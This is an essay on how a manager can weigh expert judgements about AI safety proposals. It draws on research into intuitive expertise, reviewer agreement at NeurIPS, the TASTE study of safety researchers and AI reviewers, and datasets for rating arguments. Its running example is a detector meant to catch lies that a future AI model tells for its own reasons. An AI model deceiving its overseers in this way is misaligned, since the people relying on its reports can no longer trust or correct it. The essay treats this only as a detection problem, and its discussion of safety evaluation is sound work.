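A specialist who cannot explain a forecast may still ask the manager to trust their long experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree, worked out when that is reasonable. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered a single plan, imagined how it would go and acted on it, often with success. Other researchers in his tradition had found that nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot life-threatening infections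 before blood tests came back positive, although the nurses could not at first say how. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he continued to feel certain about each candidate.

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn these regularities. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can give only if the task is predictable. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. *Expertise*, an online explanation of the two conditions, counts poker as regular,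 along with chess, because a good player's moves reliably improve the odds. It counts the stock market as irregular because prices should already reflect any public signs.

Forecasts of the behaviour of much more capable AI systems meet both conditions poorly. Developers keep changing how they build and train models, and nobody knows which patterns in today's models will last. Someone who makes a forecast about a model five years away has to wait five years for feedback, and gets it only once.

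Someone who trains detectors every week is much better placed to judge a narrower question, whether a detector has picked up the wording of an instruction instead of the lie. She learns the answer within hours, so her hunch that it has happened again deserves some weight. The same isn't true of her hunch about unrequested lies in the next model, though she may feel just as sure of it. Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Their conditions apply only to intuition, so a forecaster who doesn't meet them can still offer an argument for others to examine.

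Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. This doesn't seem to justify ignoring experts in general, because a nurse could have every ordinary bias and still recognise an infection that a novice would miss. The argument is stronger where experts have had no feedback to correct them.

Even skilled experts apply their skill inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients in 861 cases were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, then used it on new patients. The formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because people judge similar cases differently from one day to the next. Fitting such a formula doesn't require knowing the correct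 answers, so in principle the method could help with questions about safety. But it requires many similar cases described by the same few scores, and safety proposals are few and varied. The formula would also reproduce a reviewer's consistent biases.

### Judging research by its reputation

Researchers who study skilled professionals such as fire commanders most often identify the experts by asking the professionals' colleagues. This works fairly well for firefighting because the colleagues have seen the fires, so they have evidence when they say that a fire would have spread less with someone else in charge.

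Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, distinguish between judging research directly, by whether it achieves its goal, and judging it by reputation. Research has a good reputation if respected people think well of it, and they are respected largely because other respected people think well of their work. Some contributors call this "eigen-evaluation", after the eigenvectors used in calculations such as Google's PageRank, which rates a web page highly if other highly rated pages link to it. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system, so calling research on that problem good is a prediction, even if many people agree with it.

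Defenders of reputation say it may be the best guide when direct results are missing, as long as people mostly contribute their own opinions instead of just deferring to the famous. Critics answer that a group can reach agreement without weighing anyone's reputation. If several people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads and get different answers, they can go through the working together until they all see that the answer is 1,541. On this view, alignment researchers should argue about why a method would work, and a field that relies heavily on reputation has gone wrong. The critics are right when the people involved can follow the arguments, but the manager cannot follow the specialists' arguments, and a reviewer with fifty papers to get through will not follow most of them.

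A small example shows how a ranking by reputation can settle down and still mislead. Ada, Ben and Cleo are reviewing the lie detector. Ada and Ben each think there is a 10% chance that it will fail on the next model, and Cleo thinks there is a 90% chance. Each reviewer divides their trust between the other two:

| Reviewer | Trust in Ada | Trust in Ben | Trust in Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | 80% | 20% |
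| Ben | 80% | – | 20% |
| Cleo | 50% | 50% | – |

All three start with a third of the total weight. In each round, they hand their weight to the others in these proportions. Cleo has 13.3% of the weight after one round and 17.3% after two, and she soon settles at one sixth. That is the only stable value, because each round she receives a fifth of the weight the other two hold, and one sixth is a fifth of five sixths. Ada and Ben end up with five twelfths each. The starting weights don't affect the result, so Cleo would finish with one sixth even if she began with all the weight.

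A simple average of the three opinions gives a 37% chance that the detector fails, and weighting them by reputation gives 23%. Now suppose Ada and Ben take Cleo's dissent as a sign of poor judgement and cut their trust in her to 10%, as we would expect from Nguyen's account. Her weight drops to one eleventh and the group's estimate falls to 17%, although nobody has learned anything new about the detector. If the detector does fail, each adjustment has made the group's estimate less accurate, but the calculation would be the same if the detector worked. Ada and Ben could only get a good reason to trust Cleo more from evidence outside the calculation, such as an experiment whose result she predicted correctly and they did not.

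### What a reviewer can do

The manager could start by dividing up the question. Someone who builds detectors can judge whether this one has learned to recognise lies, and someone who runs deployed systems can judge whether the company could cope with the false alarms. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because people develop good intuitions about the particular tasks on which they get feedback. But nobody may specialise in whether a detector that works on this model's lies will work on the next model's, and each specialist may assume that another has checked. Narrow topics also have few specialists, many of whom will have trained together, so their agreement may be little better evidence than one opinion. Somebody should therefore judge how the parts fit together, though that person will be the hardest to choose.

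The manager can ask people outside AI safety to check some parts. A statistician can check the sampling, a security engineer can check whether anyone could tamper with the detector, and a psychologist who studies deception may know how far results from instructed lies carry over to real ones. Their fields have their own records of success, and their careers do not depend on the approval of prominent safety researchers. However, they may not notice when their usual assumptions stop holding. The statistician could correctly approve the margin of error on the 96%, and the manager could mistake this for approval of the claim about the next model. It helps to ask outsiders to write down what they checked and what they assumed.

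Reviewers can also start building the track records they lack. Before the next model is ready, each of them could write down how likely it is that the detector will catch at least 90% of the lies that the new model tells on request. An experiment will then show whether it does, and after enough such questions the manager will have some idea of who tends to be right. Ten yes-or-no questions are too few, because a person who answers them by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right, so among twenty guessers, one will probably look like an expert. Goldman points out that experts often choose correctly among a great many possible answers, which suggests asking for specific predictions, since these are harder to get right by luck.

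Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates suggests that showing reviewers their scores may not shake their confidence, so whoever combines their opinions should use the scores to weight them. But Richard Ngo, replying to Marks, argues that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones, so a reviewer with an important new idea might score no better than anyone else on questions people already know how to ask. A good record on requested lies also may not carry over to unrequested ones. Such a record is still better evidence than reputation alone, and scoring would at least expose reviewers who are overconfident about questions that experiments can answer.

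The manager should also want a reviewer like Cleo on the panel. Goldman's ratios explain why a sceptic's agreement can be stronger evidence than a supporter's. Suppose a sceptic endorses only 40% of sound proposals but 5% of unsound ones. Her endorsement has a ratio of 8, twice that of the reviewer who endorsed 80% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones. The manager learns much less from her refusal, since she turns down most sound proposals too. Kahneman and Klein's collaboration shows that rivals can sometimes agree on more precise claims than either side started with. However, they had decades of research on real outcomes to work from, and safety researchers may reach a deadlock instead.

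The manager can invite rivals without giving every opinion equal weight. Goldman points out that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. Nguyen describes a computer model in which people let everybody influence them, without first selecting the reliable ones. This worked well only when confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread. The manager can ask each side to name a result that would change its mind, and give less weight to a side that cannot. People can measure how much safety researchers disagree.

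## Measuring and improving agreement among reviewers

Suppose the company gathers a panel of specialists, and they approve the lie detector. The manager would want to know whether another equally qualified panel would have approved it too, because a verdict that depends mostly on who sat on the panel is weak evidence about the detector. To find out, the manager can have two reviewers, or two panels, judge the same set of proposals without talking to each other and count how often they agree.

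### Correcting agreement for chance

The raw count of agreements overstates reviewers' reliability when they give most proposals the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers each independently accept a quarter of the proposals at random. On average, they both accept 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, and both reject 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, so they agree on 62.5% of the proposals by chance.

If two real reviewers with the same acceptance rate agree on 74% of proposals, only the part above 62.5% is to their credit. The usual correction divides that part by the largest value it could have had:

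corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa in this case is (0.74 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or 0.115 ÷ 0.375, which is about 0.31. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than expected by chance.

### Two committees judging the same papers

The figure of 74% comes from a real experiment at NeurIPS, the conference whose reviewing Leike cited as evidence that checking is easier than producing. In 2014 the chairs of its programme, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101, but they split on the other 43, or 25.9%. With an acceptance rate of 25%, the corrected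 score is 0.31. (The committees in fact accepted 25.9% and 26.5%, which raises it to 0.33.)

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, with more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. The committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and accepting papers at random at that rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement, so the corrected score is 0.34. These figures include 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews, which are counted as agreements although neither committee decided on them. Excluding them gives 26.6% disagreement and a score of 0.31, the same as in 2014. Growth had not made the reviewing noticeably less consistent, but in both years a second committee would have rejected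 about half of the papers the first accepted.

Agreement was much worse on rare verdicts. If the conference had accepted only the papers that a committee picked for a talk, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with just 3 in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues put overall agreement under this rule at 94%, which appears to be the figure Leike quoted for the highest-rated papers. Nearly all of that agreement is on papers that both committees passed over, and the corrected score is only 0.08. The committees also flagged papers that raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 and the other 22, again with only 3 in common. They agreed on 96% of papers, for a corrected score of 0.11. A safety panel looking for a rare but serious fault could easily show the same pattern, with reviewers agreeing on nearly all proposals but seldom flagging the same ones.

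The conference asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what happened, and received answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was a borderline case and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. These cases matter most to a safety reviewer, because a single panel might have approved the faulty work without any sign of trouble. Unanimity within a panel is not much reassurance either, since for 24 papers each committee agreed internally but the two reached opposite decisions.

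After allowing for some reviewers being generally harsher than others, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the remaining variation in scores came from qualities that all of a paper's reviewers could see, and the other half from the individual reviewer's opinion.

### How often safety researchers agree

Most machine-learning papers report results on familiar kinds of test, so their reviewers have more evidence to judge by than safety researchers do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study carried out at Anthropic and published in August 2026, measured how well safety researchers agree about research proposals.

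The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some of its own and settled on 45 questions. The same model then wrote new proposals, and the team kept three for each question, 135 in all. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored these from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They judged whether each idea would make a good research project, and a mistake about that is less dangerous than a mistake about whether a finished method works.

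Four researchers first scored the proposals for each question alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals that a researcher had scored differently and checked whether the researchers in the other pair preferred the same one. Comparing across pairs was sensible, because partners who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. Ties did not count, so guessing would produce 50% agreement.

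The table shows the results alongside those from NeurIPS. The corrected scores are only roughly comparable, because choosing between two proposals is a different task from accepting or rejecting one.

| What the reviewers judged | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accept or reject | 74.1% | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accept or reject | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.34 |
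| TASTE, all first judgements | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |
| TASTE, all judgements after discussion | 49% | 50% | −0.02 |
| TASTE, strong-confidence judgements after discussion | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |
| TASTE, the final 92 pairs | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

The researchers' first judgements agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Similar quality among the proposals may partly explain this, since nearly three quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3. But it cannot fully explain it, because even when a researcher had initially scored two proposals for the same question at least two points apart, the others preferred the same one only about half the time.

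Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, but fell from 49% to 42% for medium confidence and from 56% to 46% for weak. Baig and colleagues describe a gain of 15 points, from 53% to 68%, but they compare everybody's first judgements with only the most confident later ones. Six of those points come from the higher agreement that strong-confidence judgements already had before discussion.

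The remaining 9 points could be luck. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so the margin of error would be about 12 points either way even if the comparisons were independent, and many involve the same people and proposals. About half came from one researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%. Averaging the partners' first scores gave 57%, which is some evidence that talking did more than blend two opinions, though that test was small too.

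The team later tested AI models on a final set of 92 pairs. It kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so the team then limited each proposal to ten appearances. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answers 77% of the time, but these pairs were selected for being clear, and agreement falls to about 70% without the four proposals that appear most often. About 40% of the answers still came from one researcher's preferences.

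Filtering of this kind is reasonable for building a test, which needs answers that people mostly accept. But a company deciding on one proposal cannot discard the case because its reviewers are unsure. If they report weak or medium confidence, the manager should expect a figure closer to the coin-toss figures than to 77%.

### What the researchers disagreed about

The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, assign a main cause to each of 129 disagreements, so the shares are approximate. The last column of the table is a judgement about what might help, because Baig and colleagues did not measure which causes the discussions removed.

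| Main cause | Share | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will carry over | 23% | An experiment, if one is possible |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | A decision by whoever commissioned the review about what matters most |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Discussion |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Discussion, if the other knows of it |
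| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text, and sometimes discussion |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions, and sometimes discussion |
| Other causes | 19% | Depends on the case |

Discussion is most likely to resolve disagreements caused by misreadings or by earlier work that a reviewer did not know about, which together make up about a quarter of the total. It may also clear up some of the confusion over texts and instructions, but the two largest causes would remain. In one conversation, two researchers compared ideas for studying jailbreaks. One preferred a simple first experiment to see whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model. Her partner thought this lacked novelty and favoured another idea. By the end, they understood each other. Both kept their original rankings, although she now gave the two ideas equal scores.

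A discussion like that is still useful to the manager because it shows what kind of disagreement remains. Suppose one reviewer gives the lie detector an 80% chance of working on the next model and another gives it 30%. They may discover that the first reviewer assumed the test set included lies the model told without being asked to. Learning that it didn't, she might lower her estimate to 60%. If the remaining gap comes from different expectations about how models change as they become more capable, further discussion is unlikely to give either reviewer a good reason to move, and the company should look for an experiment that would test those expectations.

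### AI models as reviewers

Baig and colleagues then tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. They gave each model the two proposals and the researchers' instructions, and asked it to estimate how likely a particular researcher was to have scored the first proposal higher. Claude Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at 41%. The margin of error is about 10 points either way. Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing, and Fable 5 was only just outside it. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best score would reach 60% about half the time.

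Fable 5 improved when it had more time to reason, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. It also improved, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score one proposal at a time. These results make luck a less likely explanation, though they come from the same 92 pairs. But the ranking changed when the team reworded the question to ask for the models' own opinions instead of predictions about a researcher. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller model, rose from 56% to 62%. Haiku's success depended heavily on a few proposals that appeared repeatedly. A difference of a few points on this test is not enough reason for a company to choose one AI reviewer over another.

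The models also had two biases that human reviewers might not think to look for. Some gave different answers when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Reversing the order moved the most affected model's probability estimates by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 16 points when it answered again with the order unchanged. The team averaged the answers from both orders, which cancels any constant preference for the first or second place, but models that were more sensitive to the order still tended to score worse.

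The other bias came from the question that had prompted the proposals. Reviewers had instructions to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in 69% of pairs with different questions but in only 31% of pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by 17 points on average. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but hiding the question takes almost no effort.

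The models' 60% and the researchers' 77% are not fully comparable, because only the researchers had discussed their judgements with a partner. When a reader raised this in the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, one of the study's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, so they had little chance to form a considered opinion.

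Later tests of research judgement use different tasks, and some of the results are more favourable to AI. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which covers decisions in long research and engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 59.7%, compared with its 48% on TASTE. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly in both orders, which independent guesses would do a quarter of the time, so this result is better than it looks beside Fable 5's 60%. In November, Hall and Myers (2026) reported in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention other analyses in which AI systems now exceed a human expert baseline in taste for experiments. None of this directly answers the question for safety proposals. The TASTE author who replied to comments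 is unsure how well judgement learned where results are easy to verify will carry over to work where they are not.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on the number of references in each. The committees would agree perfectly but choose badly. When reviewers disagree about a question that has a right answer, though, at least one of them must be wrong.

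The rate at which two reviewers agree limits what their average accuracy can be. Suppose they answer a series of yes-or-no questions and agree on 68% of them. On the other 32%, exactly one of them must be right. If they were right every time they agreed, their average accuracy would be 68% plus half of 32%, or 84%. If they were wrong every time they agreed, it would be 16%. The agreement rate alone doesn't show where in that range their accuracy falls.

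To narrow it, one has to assume something about how the reviewers make mistakes. If each is right with probability p and they err independently, then:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions with equal accuracy and make mistakes independently, 68% agreement means that each is right 80% of the time, provided they do better than chance. But reviewers who trained together or rely on the same few papers probably do not make mistakes independently. Two reviewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of questions if their mistakes are independent, and on all of them if they always make the same mistakes. A manager who saw agreement rise from 58% to 100% might therefore conclude that the panel had become more accurate when its members had only started making the same mistakes.

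The ten TASTE researchers came from two organisations and followed the same instructions. Comparing each researcher's judgments with those of the other discussion pair guards against counting one partner's persuasion of the other as agreement, but it cannot reveal an assumption that all ten share. Reviewers of the lie detector, for example, might all assume that requested and unrequested lies leave the same traces inside a model. They would then tend to approve the detector, even if the assumption were false.

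To check NeurIPS reviewers against something other than one another, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence more than truth, and accepted papers probably had fairly similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to find.

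Cortes and Lawrence also warn against consistency for its own sake, because reviewers who all make the same error will reject the same type of paper every time. For safety proposals, accepting an unsound one is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one. When reviewers err in different ways, a second panel has a good chance of catching an unsound proposal that the first one passed, but when they all make the same error, every panel the company can assemble will pass it.

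### Organising a panel

An organiser can reduce accidental disagreement without pressing reviewers to conform. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1963 paper. Experts answer a question separately, and the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually with reasons but without names. The experts then revise their answers, often over several rounds. Because they do not know who said what, they are less likely to follow the most senior person on the panel.

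In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The group then compares the estimates and discusses why they differ. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these, usually by averaging. Baig and colleagues note that their own procedure is similar. They also cite a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and others, who found that a few small groups deliberating independently could produce more accurate answers than a large crowd. That study measured accuracy against known answers, so it does not show that small-group deliberation improves forecasts that nobody can check.

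For the lie detector, a direct conversation would probably expose a misreading of the test set better, while anonymous rounds would suit a panel that included a famous researcher or the manager's boss. The organiser could also collect anonymous written estimates first and then hold a discussion. Whichever method the organiser chooses, the company should keep the first estimates. If everyone ends up near the view of the most confident speaker, the organiser can check how far they moved and ask what changed their minds.

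It would also help to divide the panel into two groups that do not confer until both have finished, giving the company a small version of the NeurIPS experiment for its own case. Agreement between the groups would not show that they were right, but disagreement would show that one group's verdict could not be relied on by itself. The organiser should ask both groups about narrow claims, since reviewers who give the proposal a general score can weigh its merits differently. Baig and colleagues similarly recommend assigning reviewers to their narrower areas of expertise.

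Reviewers may not want to spend this much time unpaid. NeurIPS does not pay its reviewers, but Baig and colleagues paid theirs at professional rates. The Alignment Journal, which publishes research on understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, also pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. Payment may make it easier to recruit people from outside the small circle of safety researchers, though a bonus for speed could discourage careful reading. The journal also lists papers that need reviewers and lets people nominate themselves. Two of the four papers on one such list had no reviewers yet. Self-nomination gives editors more candidates, but they still have to decide whether a volunteer is qualified and whether they have a stake in the result.

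The journal also publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. A company could similarly add the points still in dispute to its reviewers' notes on what they checked and assumed. The manager could then see whether a reviewer who approved the lie detector had considered unrequested lies, and a later reviewer could challenge a particular reason instead of just adding another vote.

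## Rating arguments and looking for counterexamples instead of voting on conclusions

A reviewer who challenges a particular reason needs a way to rate it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of texts that take a position on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Each text comes with objections that experts have scored for quality.

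The dataset is based on the idea that people who disagree about whether a position is true may still agree about whether an objection to it is good. For example, philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good they produce, is the right moral theory. Critics object that it conflicts with common intuitions about when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, and that it breaks down if the total good is infinite. People on both sides can agree that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central to the theory, and that the second hardly matters to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases. Cooper and colleagues note that few large philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. The dataset is about conceptual questions in roughly Carlsmith's sense. Whether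 the lie detector will catch a future model's unrequested lies is also one.

### Scoring an objection

One text in the dataset presents a short argument as a refutation of the view that facts about how things are cannot by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like plain facts, one about what a person believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true.

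One objection in the dataset is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The premise only reports what Dahlia believes, so anyone can accept it without accepting that Bertie has a duty. Another objection is that the hidden "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true. Anyone who accepts that premise also accepts that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

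Both objectors conclude that the argument fails, and for nearly the same reason, so a vote on the conclusion would count them equally. The raters could tell which objection was better without first agreeing on whether facts can ever imply duties. Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, did worse than the raters and gave the bad objection 0.9.

Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table shows invented scores for this objection to the lie-detector proposal: "The model told every lie in the test set on request. A lie it tells for its own reasons may leave different traces, so the 96% does not show that the detector would catch one."

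| Dimension | What the rater judges | Score for this objection |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false | 1.0, because the case for deployment needs the detector to catch unrequested lies |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes the claims it attacks | 0.6, because it gives a specific reason for doubt but no evidence that the traces differ |
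| Correctness | What proportion of the objection is true | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 0.9, because "different traces" is slightly vague |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing (a low score is better) | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.6 |

The overall score starts as centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the objection refutes. Raters then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. If the position is an argument, the product is the share of the argument's effect on a reader's confidence that the objection should cancel. Suppose the manager gave the detector a 30% chance of working before reading the team's case and 80% afterwards. An objection with a product of 0.6 should cancel 60% of that 50-point rise, bringing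 the manager back to 50%. An objection with a middling score can therefore be reason enough not to deploy.

Several of the scoring rules would help a safety reviewer. The objection "Most experts doubt that such detectors work" gets a strength of 0, because appeals to authority do not count. "No test can prove that a model is safe" also scores close to 0, because the team surely knew that already. An objection that the true accuracy is 93% could be correct but have very low centrality. If a text is ambiguous, raters mostly judge the objection against the plausible reading that gives it the lowest score.

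Raters normally lower an objection's strength score if a small, obvious change to the position would answer it. They make an exception for proposed methods and experiments. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an alignment technique has a loophole that its designers could easily patch, but an objection pointing out the loophole keeps its high score. This is the right rule for a reviewer, who has to judge the method as the team wrote it.

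### How closely the raters agreed

The paper describes a release of 951 objections to 442 positions. To test the ratings, four people separately scored 52 of the objections, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told not to change a score merely because someone else disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of scores with a weighted average that gave half the weight to the overall score. A distance of 0 means the scores are identical. The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best AI judge at the time, had a distance of 0.169.

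The raters' scores started fairly close together and finished closer, whereas discussion in the TASTE study had not raised agreement overall. However, some of this agreement takes little skill, because many objections in the dataset are plainly bad and easy to score near 0. Cooper and colleagues also compared each person with an average that included that person's own final scores, which makes agreement look higher.

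Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently or from expecting different amounts of detail in a refutation. The raters usually brought their scores to within 0.3 of one another in these cases, but three large disagreements remained. One was over an objection to the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection was that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The final overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison.

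The best support for the main idea comes from a single case, in which raters largely agreed on the strength of an objection while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. Cooper and colleagues don't report how much the raters agreed about the positions themselves, so we can't tell from the study how much easier it is to agree about objections than about positions.

The scores also depend heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections. The larger release of August 2026 has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, and she rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers who used part of the dataset in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) graded models against a single reference rater. Close colleagues checked Cooper's scores, and four of the six raters co-wrote the paper. They may share assumptions that philosophers or engineers elsewhere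 would reject, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

The strength score still depends on some judgements about conclusions. A reviewer who expects requested and unrequested lies to look alike inside a model might give the objection in the table 0.3, and one who expects them to differ might give it 0.9, though they would at least know what they disagreed about. The approach also depends on the assumption that good ratings of arguments lead to better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support this mainly by observing that people usually reach conclusions on philosophical questions by considering arguments.

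### Scoring AI judges

If AI systems are to judge objections, we need to know how well they do it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into a single score. LMCA makes up 60% of the score, and ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, makes up 20%. The last 20% comes from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody can predict what a model will do, or in which the model deals with near copies of itself. These questions have objectively correct answers, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that guessing would get 40% of them right.

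Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in the results to 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. A score of 0 corresponds to guessing. The practical maximum is about 91 and not 100, because human ratings are noisy and even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on LMCA:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

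A judge at the ceiling would agree with these experts about as well as they agree with one another. If the experts shared a mistake, a judge that avoided it would lose points. A judge could also get a perfect score while rating every objection 0.2 too high. As Epoch AI explains, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, and correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. This matters for safety because a company that rejected any proposal facing an objection rated above 0.7 would reject too many proposals if it used this judge, and accept too many if its judge rated everything 0.2 too low.

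AI judges seem to have trouble setting their ratings at the right level. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a small open model gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the AI-written objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. After training on expert ratings, it scored none of them that high. A company that wants to use a cut-off should first compare the judge's ratings with people's on a sample of its own cases.

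### Catching a judge in a contradiction

ACCoRD needs no expert ratings, because some answers cannot all be right whatever the truth is. Let A be the claim that the detector will catch at least 90% of the lies the next model tells on request. Let B be the claim that the next model represents lies much as the current one does. Asked about A alone, a judge gives it a 50% chance. Asked in a separate conversation about A and B together, the judge gives 70%, perhaps because the extra detail makes the story more convincing. But whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so the pair cannot be more likely than A by itself:

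P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The table shows the sum of these squared distances for the judge's two answers and for a consistent judge who says 60% both times.

| Outcome | Error with 50% for A and 70% for A and B | Error with 60% for both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.34 | 0.32 |
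| A is true and B is false | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| A is false | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The consistent answers do better in every case, so the manager can tell that the judge has made a mistake without waiting for the next model.

To build ACCoRD, Cooper and colleagues had AI models write nearly 14,000 tests of 18 types, some about probabilities and others about preferences. The researchers checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. Separate copies of the model being tested answer the related questions, so no copy can adjust its answer to fit another's.

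*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar test for concepts. A model writes text that meets a stated criterion, and then the same model judges in a new conversation whether the text meets it. An AI reviewer of the lie detector could write ten examples of a lie of omission and then classify them in a new conversation. If it rejected four of its own examples, the manager would have good reason to distrust its assessment of whether the test set covers such lies.

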